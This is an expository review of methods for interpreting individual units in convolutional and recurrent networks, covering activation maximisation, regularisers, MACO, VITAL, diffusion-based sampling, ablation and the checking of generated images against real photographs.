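# Visualising and grouping neurons in convolutional and recurrent networks: methods, findings and limits

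## Channels, recurrent cells and what it means to say that one is specialised

Artificial neural networks consist of many simple computing elements, usually called neurons. Some researchers try to work out what individual neurons do in a trained network. For networks that process images, they generate a picture that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible and look at what appears in it. For networks that process sequences, such as text or video frames, they plot the neuron's activity over time. They also group neurons that become active together.

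Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Recurrent networks take in one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a widely used recurrent network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as interchangeable in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Here, "unit" means either one channel of a convolutional layer (the whole output of one filter) or one element of a recurrent layer's state.

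The practice of describing a cell by the input that excites it began in neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording from a single cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours when they slid a black dot into their ophthalmoscope and the cell fired "like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in the history *The life of the cortical column*. They found that oriented edges excited such cells, and the input that excited a cell became known as its "preferred stimulus". In 2009 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks with activation maximisation, which computes an exciting input instead of searching for one. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) coloured text by the activity of single LSTM cells and found some that tracked quotations or the length of a line. CNNVis, the visual analytics tool in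 *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), clusters the neurons in each layer so that a person can survey a large network. Methods from artificial networks have since been applied to biological neurons too. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated a method that evolves images to excite neurons in macaque visual cortex, where the choice of stimuli had depended partly on luck.

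### What a channel is

A filter is a small grid of weights. A convolutional layer places filter k at each position of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then applies a nonlinearity, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a map of activations a_k(i,j), with one number for each row i and column j.

Suppose an image is six pixels wide and six high, with black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right. A three-by-three filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 where the filter lies wholly on black or wholly on white, and 3 where it straddles the boundary. The output is a four-by-four map in which every row reads 0, 3, 3, 0, so this channel marks edges that go from dark to light. Swapping the two halves of the image changes the 3s to −3s, which the nonlinearity sets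 to zero.

*Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the neuron at a single position from the whole channel and recommends visualising channels, because networks often contain millions of neurons. Inception V1, an image classifier, still has more than 5,000 channels across nine convolutional layers. To compare a channel's response to different images, one usually reduces its map to a single number. The average of the map above is 1.5 and its maximum is 3. The choice matters because a small object in one corner may raise the maximum a lot but barely raise the average.

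### What a recurrent cell is

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state c is its internal memory, and the hidden state h is what it passes on to the next layer and to its own next step. Karpathy and colleagues write the update as follows, with every multiplication done element by element:

```
c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × g
h_t = o × tanh(c_t)
```

At each step, the network computes f, i, o and g from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps. The input gate i (unrelated to the row number i above) sets how much new content the cell adds, and g, which lies between −1 and 1, is that content. The output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

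A hypothetical cell marks whether text is inside quotation marks. At the opening mark, f is near 0 while i and g are near 1, so c becomes about 1. On each following character, f is near 1 and i is near 0, so c stays about the same. At the closing mark, f and i are both near 0, which resets c to about 0. If the output gate is 0.1 in the middle of the quotation, the cell state c is still about 1, but the hidden state h is 0.1 × tanh(1), or about 0.08. Someone who plotted only h could wrongly conclude that the cell no longer stored this information.

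The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory like the LSTM's and carries a single state vector, h_t = (1 − z) × h_(t−1) + z × h̃_t. The update gate z sets how far the state moves towards a new candidate h̃_t, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into that candidate. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (2015) proposed the ConvLSTM for short-term rain forecasting. The ConvLSTM keeps the LSTM's gates but computes them by convolution, and each of its states is a stack of maps, so one channel is a map over positions that changes over time.

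### Correlation, selectivity and ablation

An activation correlation compares two units over the same inputs or time steps. If x_n and y_n are their activations on input n, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, Pearson's coefficient is

```
r = Σ(x_n − x̄)(y_n − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_n − x̄)² × Σ(y_n − ȳ)² )
```

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper, gives an example in which one variable always rises with the other, but along a curve, and r is only 0.78. Outliers also distort r. If two channels are almost inactive on 999 images and both very active on the thousandth, that single image can push r close to 1.

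Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks. The smallest activation gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, while tied values share the average of their positions, as *Function of Cancer Associated Genes* describes. Any relation that always rises scores 1, and a single extreme image affects the score much less. Ties are common in convolutional networks because a channel whose nonlinearity removes negative values may output exactly zero on many images.

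Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to one kind of input more than to others. A common index, which *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted from systems neuroscience, takes the unit's average activation for its best class, μ_max, and its average for all the remaining classes, μ_rest:

```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

A channel whose average activation is 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index ranges from 0, when the channel is equally active for all classes, to 1, when it is active for only one. A unit that carries a little information about every class is useful but gets a low score.

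Ablation means silencing a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring the effect on the network's output. Some authors call this a "lesion", a term from brain research. Measuring selectivity shows what a unit responds to, but ablation is needed to test whether the output depends on that unit.

Specialisation has no universally agreed definition, as Béna and Goodman (2021) acknowledge in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They define it, for part of a network, as the ability to do a sub-task independently. Below, a unit or group counts as specialised if it does a particular job that the network relies on.

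An artefact is a pattern that comes from the method or the handling of the data rather than from the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used the standard analyses of the day to find brain regions "predictive" of social emotions. Several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Those explanations cannot describe anything learned in training, because the networks have not been trained.

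### Four claims in one sentence

"This channel is a dog detector" might mean any of these:

1. Some dog-like input excites the channel.
2. The channel responds to dogs, and much less to other things, across real images.
3. The channel belongs with certain other channels, for instance a group that becomes active for animals.
4. The network uses the channel to recognise dogs.

People easily shift from one to another, partly because the same picture often accompanies all four. The usual views relate to them as follows.

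| View | Claim it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | An input can excite the unit | Whether real inputs of that kind do so |
| Real examples, weak responses as well as strong | The unit responds to that kind of input | Which part of the input matters, and whether the response has any effect |
| Activation heat map (units as rows, time steps as columns, colour for activation) | The unit responds at certain moments in the sequences on display; similar rows hint at a group | Other sequences, and any effect on the output |
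| Correlation groups | The unit belongs with certain others | Why they vary together, and whether they share a job |
| Ablation | The network uses the unit | What the unit responds to |

An input can strongly excite a unit yet reveal very little about how the unit normally responds. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output but looks to a person like coloured noise. The image is valid evidence that this input excites the unit, but it is close to useless as a description of what the unit does with photographs.

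Real images can leave it unclear what excites a unit. If a unit's strongest examples all show a bird on a branch, the cause might be the bird or the branch. The nine strongest images, which researchers commonly inspect, may also show only one of several things that excite the unit. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and a label taken from its top few images will probably be too narrow. Biological neurons can respond in the same way. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single visual neuron that might respond robustly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

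Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, break the idea of response down further. A response is sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from it, specific if it varies mostly when that feature varies, and invariant if changes in other features don't affect it. Their example is a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, activity that tracks colour will look like activity that tracks ripeness. More apples of the same sort won't separate the two, so the experimenter needs some ripe green ones.

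They treat a fourth property, functionality, separately. A response is functional if something downstream uses it. Activity might spill over into a region that plays no part in judging ripeness, and a recording there would still carry information about ripeness. A test on language models shows how much a neuron's response and its function can differ. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined descriptions of neurons that GPT-4 had written and rated among its best. As predictions of when a neuron would activate, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64 (about a third of the predicted activations did not occur) and a recall of 0.50 (they missed half of the real ones). Intervening on the neurons produced no evidence that they had a causal role in the concepts described.

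Group membership is also an unreliable guide to function. Béna and Goodman built a recurrent network from two halves of 100 units each, gave each half its own handwritten digit, and trained the network to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each half needed to receive only the parity of the other's digit, so the task favoured specialisation. Yet on two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained. With more connections than that, a network could be clearly modular in its wiring and have little or no specialisation. The later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), adds that specialisation also changes over time as information moves through the network. These groups were defined by wiring,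 but groups defined by correlated activity seem, if anything, less reliable, since a channel that responds to grass and one that responds to dogs may vary together merely because grass and dogs often appear in the same photographs.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the unit. Many people have inferred this from high selectivity, but the evidence for that inference is mixed. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that ablating most single neurons barely changes classification accuracy, and that selectivity is a poor predictor of which ones matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues in response that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because selectivity does predict reasonably well how much a unit matters for specific classes. Both findings can be right, since gains on some classes can offset a loss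 on another in the overall accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised selectivity during training. In one image classifier, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy. So a network can do without much of the selectivity it would normally learn, though this doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that if several units do the same job, ablating any one of them may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

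Silencing a whole group at once avoids some of that difficulty. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a ConvLSTM network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected its 96 hidden-state channels by eye and labelled 59 of them "path channels", because their maps seemed to mark where a box or the player would move later. They then erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current view of the board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. To control for the difference in group size, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still dropped by 41.3%. The evidence that the network relies on these channels for planning comes from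 this ablation rather than from the labels.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), writing about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, state the general rule that a correlation between two things does not show how changing one would affect the other. Even a successful intervention shows only that changing a part of the network changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the part is *the* mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask for two kinds of evidence before saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue". The neuron must activate strongly on the word and stay near zero otherwise, and manipulating it must shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

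## Generating an image that strongly activates a channel

Training changes a network's weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights frozen and changes an image to suit one unit. It looks for the image x that maximises

```
a_k(x) − λ × R(x)
```

Here a_k(x) is the activation of channel k on the image, reduced to one number, usually the average of its map. R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes unnatural in some chosen way, for instance too jagged. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The procedure runs as follows:

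1. Choose the target: one position of a channel, the whole channel, or a class score.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and use backpropagation, the calculation that training also relies on, to find how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score.
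5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by.

This is gradient ascent. It climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give the main reason for optimising an image rather than searching for photographs that strongly activate a unit. They argue that optimisation separates what causes the unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to birds and not to branches, nothing in the procedure pushes a branch into the picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions how reliable the resulting pictures are, and a very small example shows one way they can mislead.

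### A two-pixel example

For an image with only two pixels, x1 and x2, a channel with weights 3 and 4 has an activation of 3x1 + 4x2. The pixel values measure brightness relative to an average, so they can be negative. Brighter pixels would raise the activation without limit, so we require every input to have length 1, meaning x1² + x2² = 1. Gradient ascent then ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

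Now suppose that in every real input x1 = −x2, as if the camera saw only sharp edges. Only two inputs of length 1 meet this condition: (0.71, −0.71), where the weighted sum is −0.71, and (−0.71, 0.71), where it is 0.71. The generated optimum therefore has about seven times the activation of the best real input, and it never occurs in the data. Someone who saw only the optimum, with both pixels bright, would call the channel a brightness detector, but on real inputs its activation is positive only when the second pixel is brighter than the first.

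A regulariser can pull the optimum back towards the real inputs. Let R(x) = (x1 + x2)², which is zero for real inputs and positive for all others. With λ = 10, the optimum moves to about (−0.62, 0.79) and the activation falls to about 1.3. The result looks much more like a real input, but only because the penalty was written with knowledge of what real inputs look like. Nobody can write such a formula for photographs, and most of the work on this method since 2009 has gone into finding substitutes.

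### What each target does to the picture

| Target | Score to maximise | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One position of a channel | a_k(i,j) | One copy of the pattern, in the region that this position can see |
| Whole channel | Average of a_k over positions | The pattern repeats, since every copy raises the average |
| Whole layer ("DeepDream") | Sum of all squared activations | A mixture of whatever the layer already responds to |
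| Class score before softmax (the logit) | z_k | Evidence for the class, sometimes shared with similar classes |
| Class probability after softmax | exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j) | Often less clear, since suppressing other classes also raises it |

Olah and colleagues made most of their images by optimising for the whole channel. That choice partly causes the repetition in these images, so a picture full of eyes doesn't show that the channel needs more than one.

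An image for a class can be generated by maximising either the class's logit or its softmax probability, but the probability can rise without any more evidence for the class. This happens because softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has two classes, both with a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the image changes so that the other class's logit drops to −2, the target class's probability rises to 0.98, even though its own logit is still 2. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, choose logits for this reason.

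Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different cause of poor softmax pictures. The gradient of a softmax probability has that probability as a factor. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the probability starts at around 0.001, so the first steps would be tiny. Taking the logarithm of the softmax removes this factor, and they report that it works well. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over raw probabilities, so the explanation isn't settled.

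Maximising the logit for one class can also activate similar classes. For example, maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, also activates the unit for "impala", sometimes more strongly than the unit for "hartebeest". The resulting image shows features that activate the class but not what distinguishes it from similar classes. Maximising the log of the softmax is better for showing those differences.

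### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without a regulariser, the result is usually fine speckle, like the noisy "bell pepper" image described earlier. Olah and colleagues say nobody fully understands why, but they attribute an important part of the speckle to layers that skip pixels.

A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It therefore covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are 1, a small increase in pixel 3 raises the total output twice as much as the same increase in pixel 4. The gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1, and every step of the ascent adds these stripes to the image. In two dimensions the stripes become a checkerboard, and a deep network has several layers whose filters overlap unevenly like this.

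The noise is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, carefully chosen changes that cause a network to misclassify them. In both cases, many small changes that a person would ignore add up to a large effect on the network.

### Penalties, shifts and waves

**Frequency penalties** reduce the speckle directly. One such penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row that reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has 5, so the penalty favours the clean edge over the stripes. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods weaken real edges too, because an edge is a sharp change. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas more than edges, preserves them somewhat better. Another common penalty adds up the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness.

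Nguyen and colleagues interpret such penalties as prior assumptions about which images are likely. Under this interpretation, plain ascent corresponds to assuming that all images, including speckle, are equally likely, and the squared-pixel penalty corresponds to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around zero.

**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel stripes by one pixel puts its bright lines where the dark lines were, so over many random shifts the updates that would strengthen the stripes largely cancel. The same shift hardly changes an eye forty pixels wide, so the updates that strengthen it accumulate. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, each time shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels.

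With **Fourier parameterisation**, the ascent adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of these waves, some broad and some fine. The broad waves are much stronger in photographs, so the method scales the waves to make an equal step change broad shapes much more than fine grain. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

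This changes the route of the ascent but not the location of the peaks. The two-pixel example has only one peak, so ascent would still end at (0.6, 0.8). A real network has many peaks, and a different route can lead to a different one. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether their better pictures came from faster progress or from reaching better peaks.

These older tools are still used. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps in the Fourier domain with random shifts, scalings and rotations. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, the squared-pixel penalty and random transformations.

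None of these techniques improves the overall layout much. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several shiny green fragments and no whole pepper, because adding another fragment is an easy way to raise the activation. Starting from an average of real photographs, or concentrating changes near the centre, helps a little. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside image-generating networks, also relies on a good starting point. It begins the ascent from an image that the network produced with the chosen feature turned up.

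### Learned priors

Another approach replaces the hand-written penalty with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The ascent adjusts the code, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce. These images have natural colours and coherent objects. *DEXTER* (2025) instead adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, until the resulting image activates the chosen units.

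The picture's content may come from the generator rather than the unit. A convincing feather might mean that the unit detects feathers, or only that the generator draws feathers on anything bird-like. In one experiment, a classifier learned from photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generated images showed the swapped colours even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. This generator could therefore depict something outside its own training data, but it might still add smaller details, which would be much harder to notice than wrong colours.

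### Several pictures of one unit

Ascent from different random starts often ends in similar images, so running it ten times may give ten versions of one answer. Olah and colleagues generate several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

```
G_ij = Σ a_i(x,y) × a_j(x,y)
```

with the sum taken over all positions (x,y). An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places, so the matrix roughly describes the image's textures. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the matrices, which pushes the images towards different textures.

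For one GoogLeNet unit, a single generated image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that it detects fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported the fur interpretation, and they included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. Images generated for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, so that unit may be polysemantic.

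The term pushes the images to differ, which can add details that have nothing to do with the unit, and stray eyes are a common example. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) instead group the real images that excite a unit and start one ascent from the average of each group. They obtain eight distinct kinds of image for a single "grocery store" unit.

### From edges to objects in GoogLeNet

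Olah and colleagues published pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). The network had learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post that accompanied the article, describes a progression across layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and finally objects.

Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar progression in MobileNet, a much smaller classifier. Channels in its first few layers produced oriented edges and fine stripes. Channels in the middle layers produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and those in the later layers produced fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

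In both cases, the evidence is a person's description of pictures, using loosely defined categories. The broad trend is still unlikely to be an artefact of the regulariser, since the same settings produced stripes in one layer and fur in another. The evidence about any one channel is weaker, because a picture that looks like part of a dog may come from a channel that responds to something simpler, as the fur example showed.

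### MACO and the failure on deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet and poorly on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues identified one reason in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They generated ten images for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer, an image network built on attention rather than convolution. They then compared the average strengths of the waves that make up these images with those in ImageNet photographs. The generated images had far more of their energy in fine waves. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

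Their method, MACO, prevents that excess. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs. The ascent adjusts only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. This halves the number of values to adjust, and the fixed magnitudes replace the penalty, so λ is no longer needed. The only random transformations that remain are added noise and cropping.

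Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 class images for each of three networks. One measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using a classifier's internal features and is lower when the sets are more alike. MACO scored slightly better than the Fourier method, with an FID of 242 rather than 258 on a vision transformer and 313 rather than 318 on a ResNet, a deep convolutional network.

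The gain was much larger when other models classified the images. Accuracy across six of these models ranged from 48% to 97% for MACO and from 20% to 64% for the Fourier method.

They also ran a study with 174 people. Participants saw two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden and chose the copy they thought would excite a class unit more. People who had first seen MACO pictures generated for that unit did better than people who had seen Fourier pictures, who did not differ significantly from people who had seen no pictures.

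More realistic images activated the network less strongly. Removing MACO's cropping and noise raised the class logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 211 to 325. This is the same trade-off as in the two-pixel example, but in a real network. Fel and colleagues also warn that if a network relies on an unnatural feature, an accurate image of that feature may need an unnatural spectrum, which MACO cannot produce.

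Later results suggest that a natural spectrum is sometimes not enough. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to generate an image that strongly activated the six units that contributed most to each prediction, then tested whether the classifier gave that image the same class. A ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time.

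They then switched to features from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. The transformer's figure rose to 99%. So the problem there seems to come at least partly from visualising single units, and better regularisation would not fix that.

### VITAL and the statistics of real images

MACO controls how strong each wave is across the picture, but it does not prevent the same motif from appearing many times. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) is designed to address that problem. It adjusts the generated image until the network's channels show a distribution of activations similar to the one produced by real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a class, the references are photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, they are the image patches that excite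 it most.

The comparison sorts each image's activations by size, then averages the squared differences between them. For example, if a channel has activations of 5, 0, 5 and 5 at four positions in the generated image, and 0, 5, 1 and 0 in a real one, the sorted values are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 0, 0, 1, 5. The squared differences are 0, 25, 16 and 0, which average 10.25. Reducing that average means weakening two of the three strong responses, so surplus copies of the motif fade. Because sorting discards positions, the object can still appear anywhere in the image.

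Matching alone would also copy the background. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so grass channels would be active in the reference images for a beak unit. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target unit. Grass should contribute little to a beak unit, so the weighting largely removes it.

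DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text.

| Images | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | CLIP assigns the intended class | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

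The CLIP column is the most informative, because VITAL never optimises for that measure. The FID is less informative, because VITAL is designed to do something close to matching the feature statistics of real images. In a study, 58 participants also described VITAL's class images in words much closer to the true class name than the words they used for the other methods' images.

MACO's score of 29.4% is much lower than the results of Fel and colleagues, in which other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's images from a ResNet. The two groups used different ResNets and different settings, including a lower image resolution in the VITAL comparison. Görgün and colleagues also tested MACO as a rival to their own method, and may not have tuned it as carefully as it needed.

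A VITAL picture shows what the reference images have in common inside the network, so any bias in their selection also affects the picture. If every patch in the reference set shows only one of the things that excite a unit, the picture will show that one clearly and omit the others. VITAL is also slower than MACO for inner units, taking two to three minutes per image compared with 23 to 28 seconds.

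### EnergyDPS: sampling images instead of climbing to one

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to searching for a single best image, even with a good regulariser, because the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike its typical members. For instance, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is lowest for a blank grey square, which few photographs resemble.

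They propose to start from the distribution of natural images, p, and ask how little it must change for the unit's average activation to reach a chosen level. They measure the change from p to a new distribution q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if q includes images that p rules out. The answer to their question has a simple form, in which s(x) is the unit's activation and β sets how strongly it counts:

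```
q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))
```

In the two-pixel example, the two real inputs have scores of −0.71 and 0.71. If each has probability one half under p, the second input's probability rises to about 80% with β = 1 and about 99% with β = 3. The point (0.6, 0.8) has probability zero at every β because p is zero there.

For photographs, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as p. Such a model creates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes which change would raise the unit's activation, and shifts the image slightly in that direction. The method uses no text prompt, so it can in principle show features that nobody has words for.

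They tested EnergyDPS on 100 features extracted from DINOv3, a large vision model, with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They tuned each image-generation method to activate the features to a similar degree, so that none could score higher just by activating them less. Raters saw four images per feature without knowing which method had made them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a meaning. Four human raters gave average scores of 2.92 to EnergyDPS, 1.92 to MACO, and 1.95 to DiffExplainer, which works through prompts as DEXTER does. Two AI models also ranked EnergyDPS first.

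People rated these images as clearer, as expected for output from a diffusion model, but the scores don't show that the images help anyone predict what the feature will respond to. The study also did not include VITAL. The learned prior is again a concern, as Zhou and colleagues partly concede, because a natural-image prior may favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. The method also needs more time and memory than ordinary ascent.

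### Text and video

These methods require an input that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can but letters can't. A character-level LSTM typically receives each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that "a" might be (1, 0, 0, …) and "b" (0, 1, 0, …). One step of gradient ascent could turn "a" into (0.8, 0.3, −0.1, …), which isn't a letter, and rounding to the nearest letter may undo the gain in activation. According to the review *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), the studies of character-level recurrent networks therefore interpreted cells by looking at the real text that activated them most.

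One way around the problem is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) uses. Gradient ascent adjusts a probability for each possible word, and the trick turns these probabilities into a nearly all-or-nothing choice that still has a usable gradient. The resulting texts activated units more strongly than any real text found by a simple search of a large collection. Given the two-pixel example, stronger activation alone is not enough to conclude that these texts describe the units better.

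*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) studies BERT, a non-recurrent language model. The method optimises the vector that stands in for a word, and the result need not match any actual word.

Generating inputs is easier for recurrent networks that take video, because frames consist of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues describe videos generated for LRCN, which feeds the output of a convolutional network into an LSTM to recognise activities. The video for a basketball game was a series of unrelated basketball frames, with no continuous movement between them. This suggested that the network was ignoring the order of events. Shuffling the frames of real videos confirmed this, since the network's top predictions stayed much the same.

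## Checking the generated image against real images

In the basketball example, a generated video suggested that the network ignored the order of events, and tests on shuffled real videos confirmed it. Pictures of single channels need a similar check. The simplest is to see which photographs excite the channel, and how strongly.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

Suppose we have a channel, a generated picture of it, and 50,000 photographs that the network did not see in training. The check goes as follows:

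1. Write down what the generated picture suggests, for instance "black spots on white".
2. Run every photograph through the network and reduce the channel's map to one number, in the same way as for the generated picture.
3. Sort the photographs by that number and look at the nine or so strongest. These are the top-activating images.
4. Draw random photographs from lower down, for instance around the 99th, 95th, 85th and 50th percentiles, and print the activation beside each one.
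5. Look at the weakest photographs too.

The 99th percentile is the activation that 99% of the photographs fall below, so 500 of the 50,000 lie above it. The top nine make up less than 0.02% of the collection. Here is what the check might show for two hypothetical channels:

| Position in the ranking | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Top nine | Dalmatians | Dalmatians |
| 99th percentile | Dice, ladybirds, a spotted dress | Pugs, spaniels, a wolf |
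| 95th percentile | Gravel, a colander | Cats, a fur coat |
| 50th percentile | No common theme, activation near zero | No common theme, activation near zero |

Anyone who looked only at the top nine would give both channels the same label. The lower rows suggest that channel A responds to spots and channel B to furry animals.

Olah and colleagues similarly note in *Feature Visualization* that real images can show what activates a unit to different extents, whereas optimisation usually gives one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one.

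Taking every photograph above a fixed cutoff simplifies the sampling, but most of those photographs tend to be only just above the cutoff because strong activations are rare. If 400 photographs have activations between 5 and 6, 200 between 6 and 7, and 100 above 7, then more than half of those above 5 are in the lowest group. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the selection unstable, because a slightly different cutoff can replace many of the images and change what the unit seems to mean. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional toy model. At the highest activation level they tested, a hard cutoff placed 1.9% of its samples very close to the boundary, compared with 0.8% for their gradual weighting. Both figures are small, and photographs may behave differently, but printing the activations is easy and shows whether many of the selected photographs are close to the cutoff.

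### Units that respond to several things

The top nine images can also hide the fact that a unit is polysemantic. Suppose a unit's activation is between 8 and 10 for images of cats and between 6 and 7 for images of cars. If the collection contains fifty cat images, the first car image will rank fifty-first at best.

A common explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so several features have to share a unit. If cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, sharing a unit may cause few errors, since other units can indicate which is present.

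Variety among the images doesn't always mean a unit is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to many kinds of ball, and "balls" is a single idea. Their unit for cats, foxes and cars is harder to describe as one idea. People have to judge where one idea ends and another begins, and they may reasonably disagree.

The 2016 multifaceted method makes one picture for each group of real images. Olah and colleagues describe its success as limited, but they think methods based on real images can separate different kinds of input more naturally than their own diversity term, which might blend footballs and golf balls instead of showing them separately. However, a kind of input missing from the dataset can't form a group.

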